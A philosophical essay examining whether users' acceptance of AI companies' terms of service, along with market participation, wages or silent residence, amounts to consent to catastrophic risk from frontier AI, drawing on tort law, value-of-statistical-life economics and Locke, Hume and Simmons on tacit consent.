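Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside most of Europe, users accept the service "as is", without a warranty that it will be accurate, secure or free of errors. They use its output at their "sole risk" and must check it before relying on it. They are responsible for both what they type and what the model writes. They also agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account.

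Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set similar conditions for using its AI model, Claude. Because Claude can also operate software for people, users take responsibility for its actions too. They promise to indemnify Anthropic, which means covering its costs if somebody brings a claim over their use. People accept Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) by using a Google service, even without an account. The same terms cover its chatbot Gemini, its search engine and its maps.

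| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | 18, or higher where local law requires | Local minimum for an account, or a parent's permission |
| General warranty of accuracy | None | None | None |
| Most the company will pay a user | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
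| Who must indemnify the company | Businesses | Every user | Businesses |
| Clause on the risks that AI development poses to society | None | None | None |

All three companies apply these limits only as far as the law allows, and Google does not limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. If we value a life at $10 million, $240 is about one forty-thousandth of that.

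These conditions are typical of the industry. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), annotators read the European terms of six services, including those from Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. None of the companies promised any level of quality, and all reserved the right to change the service without notice and made users liable for its output. Pandit and colleagues consider this unfair because the company chooses the training data and builds the model, while the user can only reword a request and hope for a better answer.

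The American companies' terms mention harm to other people only as something a user might cause. OpenAI may close an account if its use could endanger anyone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which forms part of its contract with users, is meant to stop people from using its products to do harm. The closest thing to a warning about the technology itself is Anthropic's description of AI models as "still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety". Users then acknowledge that Claude may give wrong or outdated answers, make mistakes when it acts for them, and produce content that conflicts with the company's views, but they acknowledge nothing about the chance of a catastrophe.

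### How far the agreement reaches

By agreeing to the terms, a user can permit the developer to impose the risks that the terms describe. Suppose Claude deletes a user's holiday photographs while tidying a folder. The user accepted that it might make such mistakes, and a libertarian would say that competent adults may take that chance in return for a useful assistant.

Users who accept terms saying that a product will change have not thereby agreed to the risks of future models, just as a tenant who agrees to renovations has not agreed to let the landlord store explosives in the cellar. A developer might argue that they have, since the terms lead them to expect new models. OpenAI tells users that it is continuously developing its services, and Anthropic that its services "are novel and will change". But such clauses only allow the company to alter the product without breaking its contract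 with the customer.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users could choose whether to let the company train future models on their conversations, and told them that taking part would help those models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. This is real consent, but only to the use of data. If a user refuses, Anthropic generally leaves her conversations out and trains the model anyway. Agreeing also does not amount to consent to everything the company does with the resulting model, just as a patient who lets a hospital use her records to develop a new operation has not agreed to undergo it.

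It would be implausible to read acceptance of Google's terms more widely, as consent to frontier AI risk, because the same terms cover both Gemini and Google Maps. On that reading, someone who accepted them to find a bus stop would have consented to the risk too.

Even if a company added a clause about catastrophic risk, a user could waive only her own claims. Her neighbour has a separate claim against being put in danger, and no contract between her and OpenAI can remove it. An indemnity does not remove it either, because it only settles which party to the contract finally pays. If Claude damaged the neighbour's computer while acting for a user, and the law gave him a claim against Anthropic, he could still bring it, and Anthropic could then ask the user to cover the cost.

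Parental consent is a harder case, because parents do decide on behalf of someone else. OpenAI lets a 14-year-old use ChatGPT if a parent agrees. A parent who agrees has accepted that the child may get wrong answers to her homework. Parents may also accept a serious risk to a child's life, as when they agree to heart surgery, but only for the child's sake. Allowing a child to use a chatbot is no evidence that a parent has considered accepting a risk that serious.

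### Assumption of risk

A developer could appeal to what users do rather than to the wording of the contract. In tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, a defendant can sometimes avoid paying by showing that the victim chose to face the danger. Lawyers call this defense assumption of risk, and its Latin motto, *volenti non fit injuria*, means that a willing person suffers no wrong.

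Dorfman (2014) explains in *Assumption of Risk, After All* that American law divides the doctrine of assumption of risk into several forms. Express assumption of risk is usually a written agreement, such as the release a skydiver signs before jumping, and courts now treat it largely as a matter of contract. Implied assumption of risk depends on conduct and can be primary or secondary.

In primary cases, the defendant had no duty to protect the victim from the danger, often because it was part of the activity. A well-known example is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929). A man broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a Coney Island ride whose moving belt threw people off their feet. He had watched others fall before he stepped on, and New York's highest court held that he had accepted the obvious danger of falling. Under a similar Vermont statute, people who take part in sports accept dangers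 that are "obvious and necessary".

In secondary cases, the defendant has already been careless, and the victim knows this but goes ahead, as when someone accepts a lift from an obviously drunk driver. American courts have mostly merged this form into the rules on victims' own negligence, which in most states reduce the damages instead of ruling them out.

Dorfman thinks these divisions hide what the cases have in common. For him, the question is whether the victim chose to encounter a known risk. The choice need not involve a contract or be reasonable. Some critics reply that choosing to face a risk is different from releasing the person who created it from liability, as with the taxi passenger who permitted the jump but insisted that the driver pay for any crash. If they are right, a user who knowingly accepted frontier AI risk might still be owed compensation.

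But if Dorfman is right, assumption of risk binds only participants, not bystanders, because it rests entirely on the victim's own choice. If the Flopper's belt had come loose and struck a woman walking past, the park could not have answered her claim by pointing out that the riders were willing, because she had not chosen to ride.

The doctrine does not fit AI users much better. The man at Coney Island could have avoided the danger by staying off the ride, but a person faces the same risk of extinction from AI whether or not she has a ChatGPT account. Unlike a bystander, a user has chosen to encounter some risks, but these are the risks of the product itself, such as bad medical advice or a leaked conversation.

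The user must also have known about the risk. The test is subjective, so it depends on what this particular user knew, and a user who has never heard that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe has not assumed that risk. Many users have heard this, but knowing about a risk is not the same as accepting it. A man who knows he lives downstream of a cracked dam does not accept the danger by buying electricity from the company that owns the dam.

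### One person in seven

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or 15% of the world's eight billion people. Even if all of them had validly waived every claim against OpenAI, the company would still lack permission from the other 6.8 billion. If a catastrophe killed a million people at random, about 850,000 of the dead would be among those 6.8 billion.

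Adding up the users of Gemini, Claude and other products is not a reliable way to count the people who have accepted some developer's terms, because many people use two or three chatbots and would be counted more than once. Companies also count over different periods, some by the week and others by the month, and a weekly count leaves out people who accepted the terms long ago and then stopped using the product. But the argument does not depend on an exact figure, because even if half of humanity had accepted some developer's terms, about four billion people would have accepted none.

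Agreeing to one company's terms does not mean agreeing to another's. Someone who uses only Claude has not waived any claims against OpenAI or Google, although a catastrophe caused by either company would kill her too.

### Terms that nobody reads

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), the communication scholars Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how carefully people read what they agree to. They asked 543 American university students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. 74% of the students skipped its privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The policy would have taken 29 to 32 minutes to read at a normal speed, but the students who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it.

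The students could not skip the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had included unusual clauses. One allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, and another required users to hand over their first-born child as payment for the network. The researchers found that 98% of the students missed these clauses.

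Students taking part in a study may be less careful than people with something at stake, but Pandit and colleagues cite several other studies that also found that consumers rarely read or understand such documents. Their own work suggests that even careful reading is not enough. They had two annotators answer 59 questions about the terms of each of six AI services. The annotators' answers differed 86 times, either because one had missed something or the two had understood it differently. The team also had trouble finding the terms for Microsoft's Copilot, because the link led to a marketing page.

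Yet people may have good reason not to read the terms. If 1.2 billion users each spent fifteen minutes reading OpenAI's terms, that would take 300 million hours, and hardly any of them could change a word. Randy Barnett, a libertarian legal scholar, defends unread agreements in *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002). He imagines asking a dear friend to seal a written request in an envelope, and promising to do whatever the friend has written. The promise may be rash, but Barnett sees no reason why a person could not make it. In his view, someone who clicks "I agree" likewise commits herself to terms she has not seen, because she has communicated her consent. Communicating consent is also enough on Bolinger's account.

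This seems right for ordinary terms. A user who skips the liability clause and later discovers that OpenAI will pay her no more than $100 cannot complain that nobody told her. She could have read the clause, and she probably guessed that it would favour the company.

But Barnett does not think people agree to terms that would radically surprise them. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, similarly excludes a term from a standard form if the company has reason to believe the customer would have refused to sign had she known about it. This is why no one thinks the students in the experiment owed NameDrop a child. An unread clause that accepted a 3% chance of human extinction in exchange for help with emails would fail for the same reason.

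Anyone who signs a document without reading it accepts, at most, what it contains. The students could have found the first-born clause by reading for a quarter of an hour, but OpenAI's current terms don't ask ChatGPT users to accept frontier AI risk.

Before a user's first conversation, a developer could show her the range of serious estimates of the chance of extinction and ask whether she accepted this risk. If she understood the question and clicked yes, she would have given informed and express consent. But if she clicked no, she would still face the risk and would only lose access to the chatbot, so the developer would not have left the decision to her.

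### Use at work

OpenAI tells people that they are free to stop using its services at any time. This is true for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan dinners, and she agrees to the terms voluntarily in the ordinary sense. Her agreement is voluntary even though every rival offers much the same conditions, as Pandit and colleagues found, because a lack of better offers is not a threat and she can still cook without a chatbot.

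An accountant whose firm requires her to use AI has often made no agreement with the developer, because the firm has a business account under separate terms. Google requires an authorised representative of the organisation to accept its terms, so the accountant may never see them. The firm can agree to pay for the service and to bear its legal costs, but it cannot waive her claim against being exposed to a chance of death, because that claim does not belong to the firm.

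She may instead have opened a personal account with her work email address. Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow such an account to be linked to the employer's, which lets the employer's administrator monitor and control it. She did click to agree, but she did so because she might have lost her job if she refused.

Whether this makes her agreement involuntary depends on what the employer may rightly demand. Employers routinely tell people which software to use, and an accountant dismissed for refusing to use spreadsheets could hardly claim that her firm had coerced her. A developer can add that it made no threat itself. Nineteenth-century courts took a similar view of dangerous work, often denying compensation to injured workers on the ground that the workers had known about the danger and stayed in the job. Dorfman quotes a legal scholar who wrote in 1906 that if one job was dangerous, a competent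 American workman could probably find another. Few people now find this convincing, and even Dorfman, who wants to revive assumption of risk, calls those cases infamous.

The spreadsheet comparison supports only the firm's right to choose its tools. It might show that the accountant has freely accepted the errors an AI system makes in her work, but her compliance doesn't show whether she thinks anyone should build a more powerful system. She might strongly oppose that while using the current one every day.

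### The "Do not accept" campaign

In November 2026, a public campaign presented the dangers of AI as terms and conditions. Its website, *Do not accept*, lists what it says AI companies have "signed you up for". The first entry is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control". In later entries, the reader accepts that the companies do not understand how their systems work and that they will keep going because somebody else might build the same thing first. The reply "You don't have to accept this" follows each entry.

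The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, runs the campaign and made it with the creative agency Don't Panic. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with" superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the post, MIRI also planned to show a film in cinemas and put up advertisements in New York.

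None of these sentences appears in the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the list is false if taken literally. As satire it makes a fair point, because the companies are imposing a risk that their terms do not ask anyone to accept. Some of the wording also overstates the evidence. Beside the entry "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone", the website cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers with the figure "38–51 of every 100". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports this as the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A 10% chance is alarming, but it does not make the outcome very likely.

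The forum post says that people should hear about extinction risk but that the campaign is unlikely to persuade many of them. The campaign does not define superintelligence, and the film shows what people would lose without explaining why AI would take it from them. These omissions would be a serious fault in a request for consent, but they matter less for a refusal. People keep their claim against being put at risk even if they do not understand the risk, just as a patient who has understood nothing about a proposed operation may still refuse it.

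## Market participation, prices and wages as consent

Most of the 6.8 billion people who do not use ChatGPT still buy things, and many of them have jobs or savings. As businesses adopt AI, these people may pay lower prices, earn more or get a better return on their pensions. If such gains are payment for bearing frontier AI risk, people who keep accepting them may have agreed to the risk without opening an account with a developer.

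### Posner's lottery ticket

The legal scholar Richard Posner gave this idea its best-known form. In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* (1980), he tried to show that judges can choose the most efficient legal rule and still respect people's autonomy. A rule is efficient in the Kaldor-Hicks sense if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. As an article in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, points out, the winners do not actually have to pay, so an efficient rule can leave some people worse off without compensation.

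Posner answered that many of these people have already been compensated. He argued that a woman who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, unless somebody cheated or forced her. He thought similar bargains were common in the market. A man who buys land in a factory town pays less because the factory might close. If it does close and the land loses value, the low purchase price has already compensated him. This is ex ante compensation, meaning payment for bearing a risk, made before anyone knows whether harm will follow.

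Posner extended the argument to legal rules that nobody chose. Under a negligence rule, unlike strict liability, a driver who injures someone must pay only if he was careless. Suppose all drivers are alike, and insurance against both causing and suffering injuries costs each of them $1,000 a year under strict liability but $900 under negligence. If a careful driver injures another driver under the negligence rule, she can claim nothing from him, but the rule has been saving her $100 a year. Posner argued that she has consented to the loss. He accepted that she never said so, and compared her consent to the terms courts supply when a contract has a gap.

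An AI developer could make the same argument. If AI makes medicine and groceries cheaper, everyone who buys them gets a little money in advance for bearing the risk of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, they are in the same position as the woman with the losing ticket.

### Being paid is not agreeing

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman objected that compensation does not imply consent, whether it is paid before or after the loss. The lottery player consented by buying a ticket. Suppose instead that a stranger pushes $10 through your letterbox with a note saying that there is now a 1 in 10,000 chance that he will take your car. If the car is worth $20,000, your expected loss is $2, so he has compensated you five times over. But you have not agreed to anything, so it would still be theft if he took the car.

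In *Why Efficiency?*, Dworkin (1980) objected that having an interest in a rule is different from consenting to it. It might be very much in a homeowner's interest to sell her house for twice its value. That is a reason to expect her to accept such an offer, but the buyer may not move in until she does.

Posner could reply that the expectation is enough, because rational people would all consent to the most efficient rules. Coleman's response, as Craswell (1992) summarizes it, is that if the only reason to think people would have consented to a rule is that it is efficient, appealing to their imagined consent only restates the argument from efficiency.

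Some strong supporters of free markets agree with the critics here. According to Mises Daily, an actual exchange shows only that both sides expected to gain from it. Someone who has made no exchange with an AI developer has not shown that they expect to gain from one.

Posner is right about the man who bought land in the factory town, provided that he knew the factory might close. He could have bought land elsewhere, and he agreed to a price that reflected the risk. The injured driver made no such agreement. Posner can still say that the negligence rule treats her fairly, since she saves as much on insurance as other drivers and exposes them to the same danger. This is a good argument for the rule, but it appeals to fairness rather than consent. It also depends on the risk being reciprocal, meaning that people impose it on one another in roughly equal measure. A pedestrian who has never driven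 saves nothing on car insurance and still cannot claim compensation from a careful driver who hits him. Most people's position with frontier AI is closer to the pedestrian's than to the driver's.

### The price of a dangerous job

Wages are better evidence of consent than insurance premiums, because people do agree to take jobs. Suppose a builder can work on the ground or on high roofs. The roofing job pays $1,000 a year more and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. If 10,000 builders choose the roofs, they earn an extra $10 million between them, and on average one more of them dies each year. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life:

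$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

Economists estimate how much people value a lower risk of death by comparing wages in many jobs with different death rates, adjusting for education and other things that affect pay. They also look at what people spend on safer products, and survey them about what they would pay for safety.

American regulators rely heavily on studies that estimate the value of a statistical life. Waisman (2025) explains in *At Risk with No Benefit* that cost-benefit analysis has dominated federal decisions about risk since 1981, when President Reagan required agencies to use it for all major regulations. A 2003 review found that most studies put the value of a statistical life between $3.8 million and $9 million. Many recent studies put it between $9 million and $11 million, and agencies now use about $10 million. A safety rule that would cost $12 million and prevent one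 death would therefore fail the analysis.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Waisman quotes, says that the government puts a value on reducing small risks, typically of around 1 in 100,000, and not on life itself. The $10 million figure therefore does not mean that anybody would sell her life for that amount.

A roofer who knows the danger and could have taken safer work has consented to the risk in exchange for her pay, but it is less clear what her choice shows about anyone else. People who take dangerous jobs are often those who mind danger least, so the pay that attracts them might not attract their neighbours. *Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette 1991) reports a poll in which only 10 to 12% of Americans said they would voluntarily live within a mile of a nuclear power plant or a hazardous waste facility. A developer who learned what payment that minority would accept would still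 not know what everyone else would accept.

### Pricing frontier AI risk

At $10 million per statistical life, a 1% risk of death has a price of $100,000. Paying that to 8.2 billion people would cost $820 trillion, nearly seven years of world economic output at roughly $120 trillion a year. Even the lowest value in the 2003 range, $3.8 million, gives a total of $312 trillion.

| Risk of death to each person | Price per person | Price for 8.2 billion people | Equivalent in world output |
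|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $820 billion | 2.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion | 25 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $82 trillion | 8 months |
| 1% | $100,000 | $820 trillion | 7 years |
| 3% | $300,000 | $2,460 trillion | 20 years |
| 50% | $5 million | $41,000 trillion | 340 years |

A developer could object that these prices come from a rich country. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average. If the value of a statistical life falls proportionally, a 1% risk costs about $17,000 a person, or $137 trillion for everyone, which is still more than a year's world output. But scaling the value by income makes it cheaper to endanger a poor person than a rich one. Within the United States, federal agencies avoid that result by using one average value for everybody.

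The developer might also say that AI will make the world rich enough to pay. If AI doubled world output and everyone shared equally in the gain, the extra $120 trillion a year would cover the $820 trillion in about seven years. However, people would bear much of the risk before receiving most of the money, and nothing obliges developers to share the gains equally.

In any case, the method does not work for risks this large. As Waisman explains, economists derive the value of a statistical life from very small risks. The last row of the table implies that people would accept an even chance of death for $5 million and, by the same arithmetic, certain death for $10 million. Hardly anyone would accept certain death for that sum, because they would not live to spend it. The payment a person requires therefore rises faster than the risk.

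Beyond some level of risk, no payment may be enough. Suppose a woman's life now has a value of 1, death has a value of 0, and no amount of money could raise the value of her life by more than 5%. If she accepts a probability *p* of death in return for unlimited wealth, the expected value of her life is (1 − *p*) × 1.05, compared with 1 if she refuses. She should accept only if *p* is no more than 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The 5% is invented, but any limit on how much money can improve a life puts some ceiling on the risk worth accepting. For a person who already has what she wants, the ceiling might be well below 1%.

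A danger that would kill everyone at once raises further problems. The $820 trillion is the price of 82 million deaths, and the calculation gives the same total whether 82 million people are certain to die or there is a 1% chance that all 8.2 billion will, though these are very different prospects. The roofer's extra pay reflects the chance that she will die while everyone else lives on. Her children would keep the money, and she may have taken the job for their sake, but in an extinction they would die too. Customers who stay on the ground can compensate 10,000 roofers for their risk, but if everyone is at risk, people can only compensate one another.

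Wages also could not show how much extra pay workers would want for bearing the risk of extinction from AI, even if every worker had thought hard about it. Roofers earn more because people who dislike the danger can take another job. But changing jobs protects no one from extinction, so an employer who pays nothing extra for that risk loses no staff. Wages would be the same whether workers found the risk acceptable or outrageous, so the lack of extra pay is not evidence that they accept it.

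### Do dangerous jobs show what people accept?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that wages show how much workers value their safety, even in ordinary dangerous jobs. A father may take a job in a mine because he sees it as his duty to feed his children, not because he has decided that a slightly higher chance of death is worth $1,000 to him. The same man may join a union that demands safer mines, or vote for a party that promises them. Economists who look only at his wages leave out the views about risk that he expresses through his union or his vote.

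Shrader-Frechette argues that people who take dangerous jobs often have neither the education nor the alternatives needed to give genuine consent, while people who have both are unlikely to take such jobs. If she is right, wage studies draw much of their evidence from the workers whose consent is most doubtful.

Economists have a good answer to part of this. A poor worker still makes a choice, and banning the dangerous job takes away the option she thought best without giving her a better one. If the law makes her employer buy safety equipment, he may cut her wages to pay for it, though she might have preferred the money. Workers also don't all need to know the exact risk. If enough workers avoid a firm they know is dangerous, it has to raise its pay, and the less informed workers earn more too. Economists can also check their estimates against surveys and the prices of safer products.

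These replies support letting people take dangerous jobs that they have been offered and could turn down. They do not justify a developer imposing risk on people to whom it has made no offer.

Shrader-Frechette also reports how inconsistent American safety regulation was before Congress tried to improve it in 1982. Car safety rules assumed spending of $30,000 per passenger's life saved, while steel industry rules assumed $5 million per steelworker's, more than 160 times as much. Her critics could use these figures against her, because every government has to decide how much to spend on safety, and if it refuses to put a value on reducing risk, its agencies will still trade lives for money, only less consistently. This is a strong reason for regulators to use a single figure, but a figure can help them spend a limited budget without showing that the people at risk have agreed to anything.

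### Risks without benefits

Waisman argues that the value of a statistical life is the wrong guide when the people at risk do not benefit from the activity. One of his examples is a meat processing plant that releases toxic chemicals into a river. People downstream live on shellfish from the river, and the chemicals can make the shellfish deadly. These people may never buy the company's meat or work in its plant. They bear a risk of death while the benefits go to the company's customers, employees and shareholders.

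Suppose each of 100,000 people downstream has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from the pollution, and preventing it would cost the company $12 million. At $100 for each person's risk, prevention is worth only $10 million, so a cost-benefit analysis would let the company go on polluting. But nobody pays the people downstream the $100. Waisman thinks this approach fails even on its own terms, because it does not accurately measure how a regulation affects people's overall well-being. He adds that even if it did, it would not give enough weight to who bears the risks and who gets the benefits.

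Waisman is less critical when the danger comes from using a product. Someone who buys a cheap ladder benefits from the lower price, and if the law required a safer ladder, she would usually pay for the improvement. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to consider what she would choose to spend on safety. For workplace risks, he rejects the single average value but thinks that what individuals would pay to reduce their own risk is still relevant.

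Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that people who lose from one decision gain from others. The people downstream may ride on safer buses because an agency used the same method to decide where to spend money. If governments always choose the policy with the largest net benefit, most people should gain more than they lose over a lifetime, and taxes can help those who do not. Waisman's own view is similar. He thinks the best justification for imposing such risks is that they belong to a wider practice of risk-taking that benefits the people it endangers.

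This reply is less convincing for frontier AI. Someone who loses $100 because of one regulation can gain it back from the next, but no later gain can make up for extinction. A developer can fairly say that AI differs from the meat plant because almost everyone may benefit from better medicine or cheaper goods. That weakens Waisman's objection, since a woman who will probably benefit has less reason to complain that she bears the risk only for other people's benefit. But it doesn't show that she consented, because, as Coleman argued, being compensated is different from agreeing.

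### Buying goods made with AI

Suppose a bakery uses AI to predict how many loaves it will sell. It throws less bread away and cuts its prices. A customer who buys a loaf agrees to pay the baker and to take the bread. She probably does not know that AI was involved, and she has no dealings with the company that built it.

Even if she knew, she could hardly avoid AI altogether. Her supermarket, bank and electricity supplier may all use it without having to label their products. She could easily go without one loaf, but refusing every product that involves AI would mean giving up most of modern life, and it would barely change her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

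Purchases can sometimes show what people accept. If eggs from caged and free-range hens are clearly labeled and sold side by side, a shopper who chooses the cheaper caged eggs shows she is willing to buy them. If bread labels said whether the baker used AI, her choice might show that she doesn't mind bakers using it, but not that she accepts a chance of extinction, because she faces the same chance whichever loaf she buys.

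The savings are also unlikely to be large enough to count as full compensation. If AI saved each person $300 a year, that would compensate them for a yearly risk of 3 in 100,000 at the rate implied by American wages. Compensation for a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier AI example, would be $10,000 at the same rate, so the savings would cover about 3% of it.

### Holding AI shares through a pension

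Many people own part of an AI company without having decided to. British employers must automatically enrol most of their workers in a pension. The money usually goes into a default fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies, typically including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. A nurse with such a pension profits when these companies do well, so a developer might say she is a willing partner in what they do.

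She could refuse by leaving the pension, but she would lose her employer's contribution. Some schemes would let her move to a fund without these companies, though she would first have to find out what she owns. Another investor would then buy the shares, and the companies would carry on as before.

An investor who stays in a fund agrees that her savings may lose value. Her case is close to Posner's example of the land buyer, because investors expect higher returns from shares than from a bank account to compensate for the chance of losing money. But a woman who holds shares in an airline has not agreed to let its pilots fly drunk over her house, and the fund investor has likewise accepted only the risk to her savings.

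Suppose a wealthy investor has read about the dangers of AI and puts money directly into a developer. Unlike the nurse, he has chosen this company over thousands of others, and his money helps pay for its next model. It would be odd for him to complain that the company is putting him at risk by doing what he gave it money to do. He may well have consented to the risk from that model, although he may also share the blame for imposing it on everyone else.

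### Working for a firm that uses AI

A hospital receptionist may never use the AI system her employer buys to schedule appointments. She agreed to do certain work for a certain wage, and her contract probably does not mention AI. If the system makes the hospital more efficient and she gets a pay rise, the hospital is rewarding her work or encouraging her to stay, not offering the money in exchange for permission to endanger her.

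The receptionist is free to resign, but resigning would not protect her from frontier AI risk the way it protects the roofer from falling off roofs. She would lose her income and still face the risk, so her decision to stay cannot show that she thought the risk worth taking.

An engineer at the company that builds the AI is much better informed and probably has better alternatives. She knows that some of her colleagues fear a catastrophe, and another firm would gladly hire her. Resigning would barely reduce her own risk, so her high salary, like the receptionist's wage, is not payment for bearing it. But unlike the receptionist, she helps to create the risk. If she builds a dangerous model knowingly and willingly, she can hardly object that the company wrongs her by training it, and she has probably waived that claim by her conduct. Her waiver does not extend to her husband and children,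 who face the same danger.

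## Silence and continued residence as tacit consent

An engineer who knowingly builds a dangerous model has done something that could count as accepting the risk. Most people have only stayed silent and gone on living in countries where AI development is legal. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether silence and continued residence can amount to consent to being governed, and a developer could argue that they amount to consent to frontier AI risk as well.

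### Locke's traveller and Hume's ship

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) argues that because people are naturally free, only their own consent can make them subject to a government. Few people have ever given such consent in words, so Locke looks for it in their conduct. He holds that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether they own land there, take a lodging for a week, travel on the highway or are merely present in the country.

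Locke limits this consent. The duty to obey lasts only as long as the enjoyment, so a man who sells his land may join another country or found a new one in some empty part of the world. Obeying a country's laws doesn't make him a member of it. Only an express promise does that, and it binds him for life. Parents also can't consent for their children, who are born subjects of no government and choose one when they grow up.

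If Locke is right that residence is tacit consent, a woman who lives in California has agreed to obey the law, so she may not cut the power to a data centre. But she made that agreement with the government, not with the AI developer. Similarly, if the law allowed her neighbour to keep a tiger, she might have a duty not to break in and shoot it, but she would not have given him permission to endanger her. The developer could reply that the government has permitted the danger on her behalf, but that depends on what elections entitle a government to permit. Locke also held that a parent's agreement cannot bind her children, so the woman's silence could not bind hers.

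David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), calls the people's consent the best foundation for government, but thinks that hardly any government has had it. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can escape the captain's authority only by leaping into the ocean and drowning. Nobody would say that the man consents to that authority by staying on board.

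Hume also argues that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. In the revolution of 1688, a majority of some seven hundred men decided who would rule nearly ten million. Hume does not doubt that most of the ten million accepted the decision willingly, but they had no say in it.

Many people seem to regard AI in the same way. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults agreed that products using AI make them nervous, and describes the public as seeing AI's expansion as almost inevitable. Someone who thinks AI is coming whatever she does is not making a decision when she keeps quiet about it.

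Hume recognises one fairly good case of tacit consent, a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The people who bought houses beside Rothbard's airport were in a similar position because they knew about the noise. Someone who moves in next to a data centre may also have accepted its hum. But a woman who moves from Lisbon to San Francisco faced the same risk of extinction from AI in Lisbon, so her move is not evidence that she accepts it.

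### When silence counts

Silence can be real consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives the example of a chairman who announces at a board meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. The chairman asks for objections, and nobody speaks. By staying silent, the members give him a right to move the meeting, which he did not have before, and take on a duty to attend on Tuesday, as fully as if they had all said "aye".

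Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent:

1. People know that the situation calls for their consent. A board member who is asleep, or who has not heard the question, consents to nothing.
2. They have a definite and reasonably long period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends. Otherwise a member might keep quiet because she thinks she can still object tomorrow.
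4. Objecting is reasonably easy. If tradition required objectors to turn a perfect back handspring, most members would stay silent because they could not do one.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences. If the chairman were also the local magistrate and jailed anyone who disagreed, silence would show only that the members were afraid of him.

The last two conditions can be met even if objecting causes some discomfort. A member who keeps quiet because she is nervous, or because the chairman might not give her a lift to the station, has still consented. Simmons adds that people can settle the matter by confirming that they meant their silence as consent, though hardly anyone asks them in politics.

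On this account, consent is an act and does not depend on how the person feels about it. A board member who hates early mornings but says nothing has agreed to the Tuesday meeting. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, an online guide to an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of someone who consents without approving because she is embarrassed to be the only dissenter. People can also approve without consenting, as when a shareholder who was not present for the decision thinks Tuesday is an excellent choice.

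Simmons thinks Locke and many later writers overlooked the difference between signs of consent and acts that merely "imply" consent. A sign of consent is an act that expresses an intention to consent, given the conventions of the setting. A person whose act merely implies consent has not actually consented. Some of these acts show that she would have agreed if asked. Some would be pointless unless she were ready to agree, such as telling her friends that only an idiot would refuse. Others may bind her as if she had agreed, such as joining a game of baseball, after which it would be wrong to ignore the umpire.

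Suppose a man writes online every day that AI will cure cancer and that only fools want to slow it down. He would very probably accept the risk if a developer asked him, but he has not yet waived any claim. Locke's traveller has not consented either. Simmons thinks that if using the highway gives the traveller a duty to obey the law, that duty must come from fairness or gratitude.

Some philosophers defend a looser notion of tacit consent. Busbee (2023), in *Tacit Consent*, describes Craig Carr's argument that people who start playing chess or tennis tacitly agree to the rules, and that people who associate themselves with a country likewise agree to its laws. Busbee replies that players decide to join a game, whereas most people are born into their country. Carr's comparison might cover someone who takes a job at an AI company, but most people exposed to frontier AI risk made no such decision.

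The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also makes consent somewhat easier to give than Simmons does. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, Raz counts any behaviour as consent if the person believes three things about it: that it will change what somebody else may or must do, that it will have this effect because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it in this way. She does not have to act for the purpose of consenting. If a notice at a park gate states that everyone who enters must follow certain rules, a man who reads it and walks in has consented to them, even if he only wants to sit in the sun.

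Even on Raz's definition, silence about AI is not consent. A woman who has never said anything about AI does not believe that her silence permits OpenAI to endanger her. She also does not think that other people take it as permission, because no notice or custom gives silence that meaning.

### Nobody put the question

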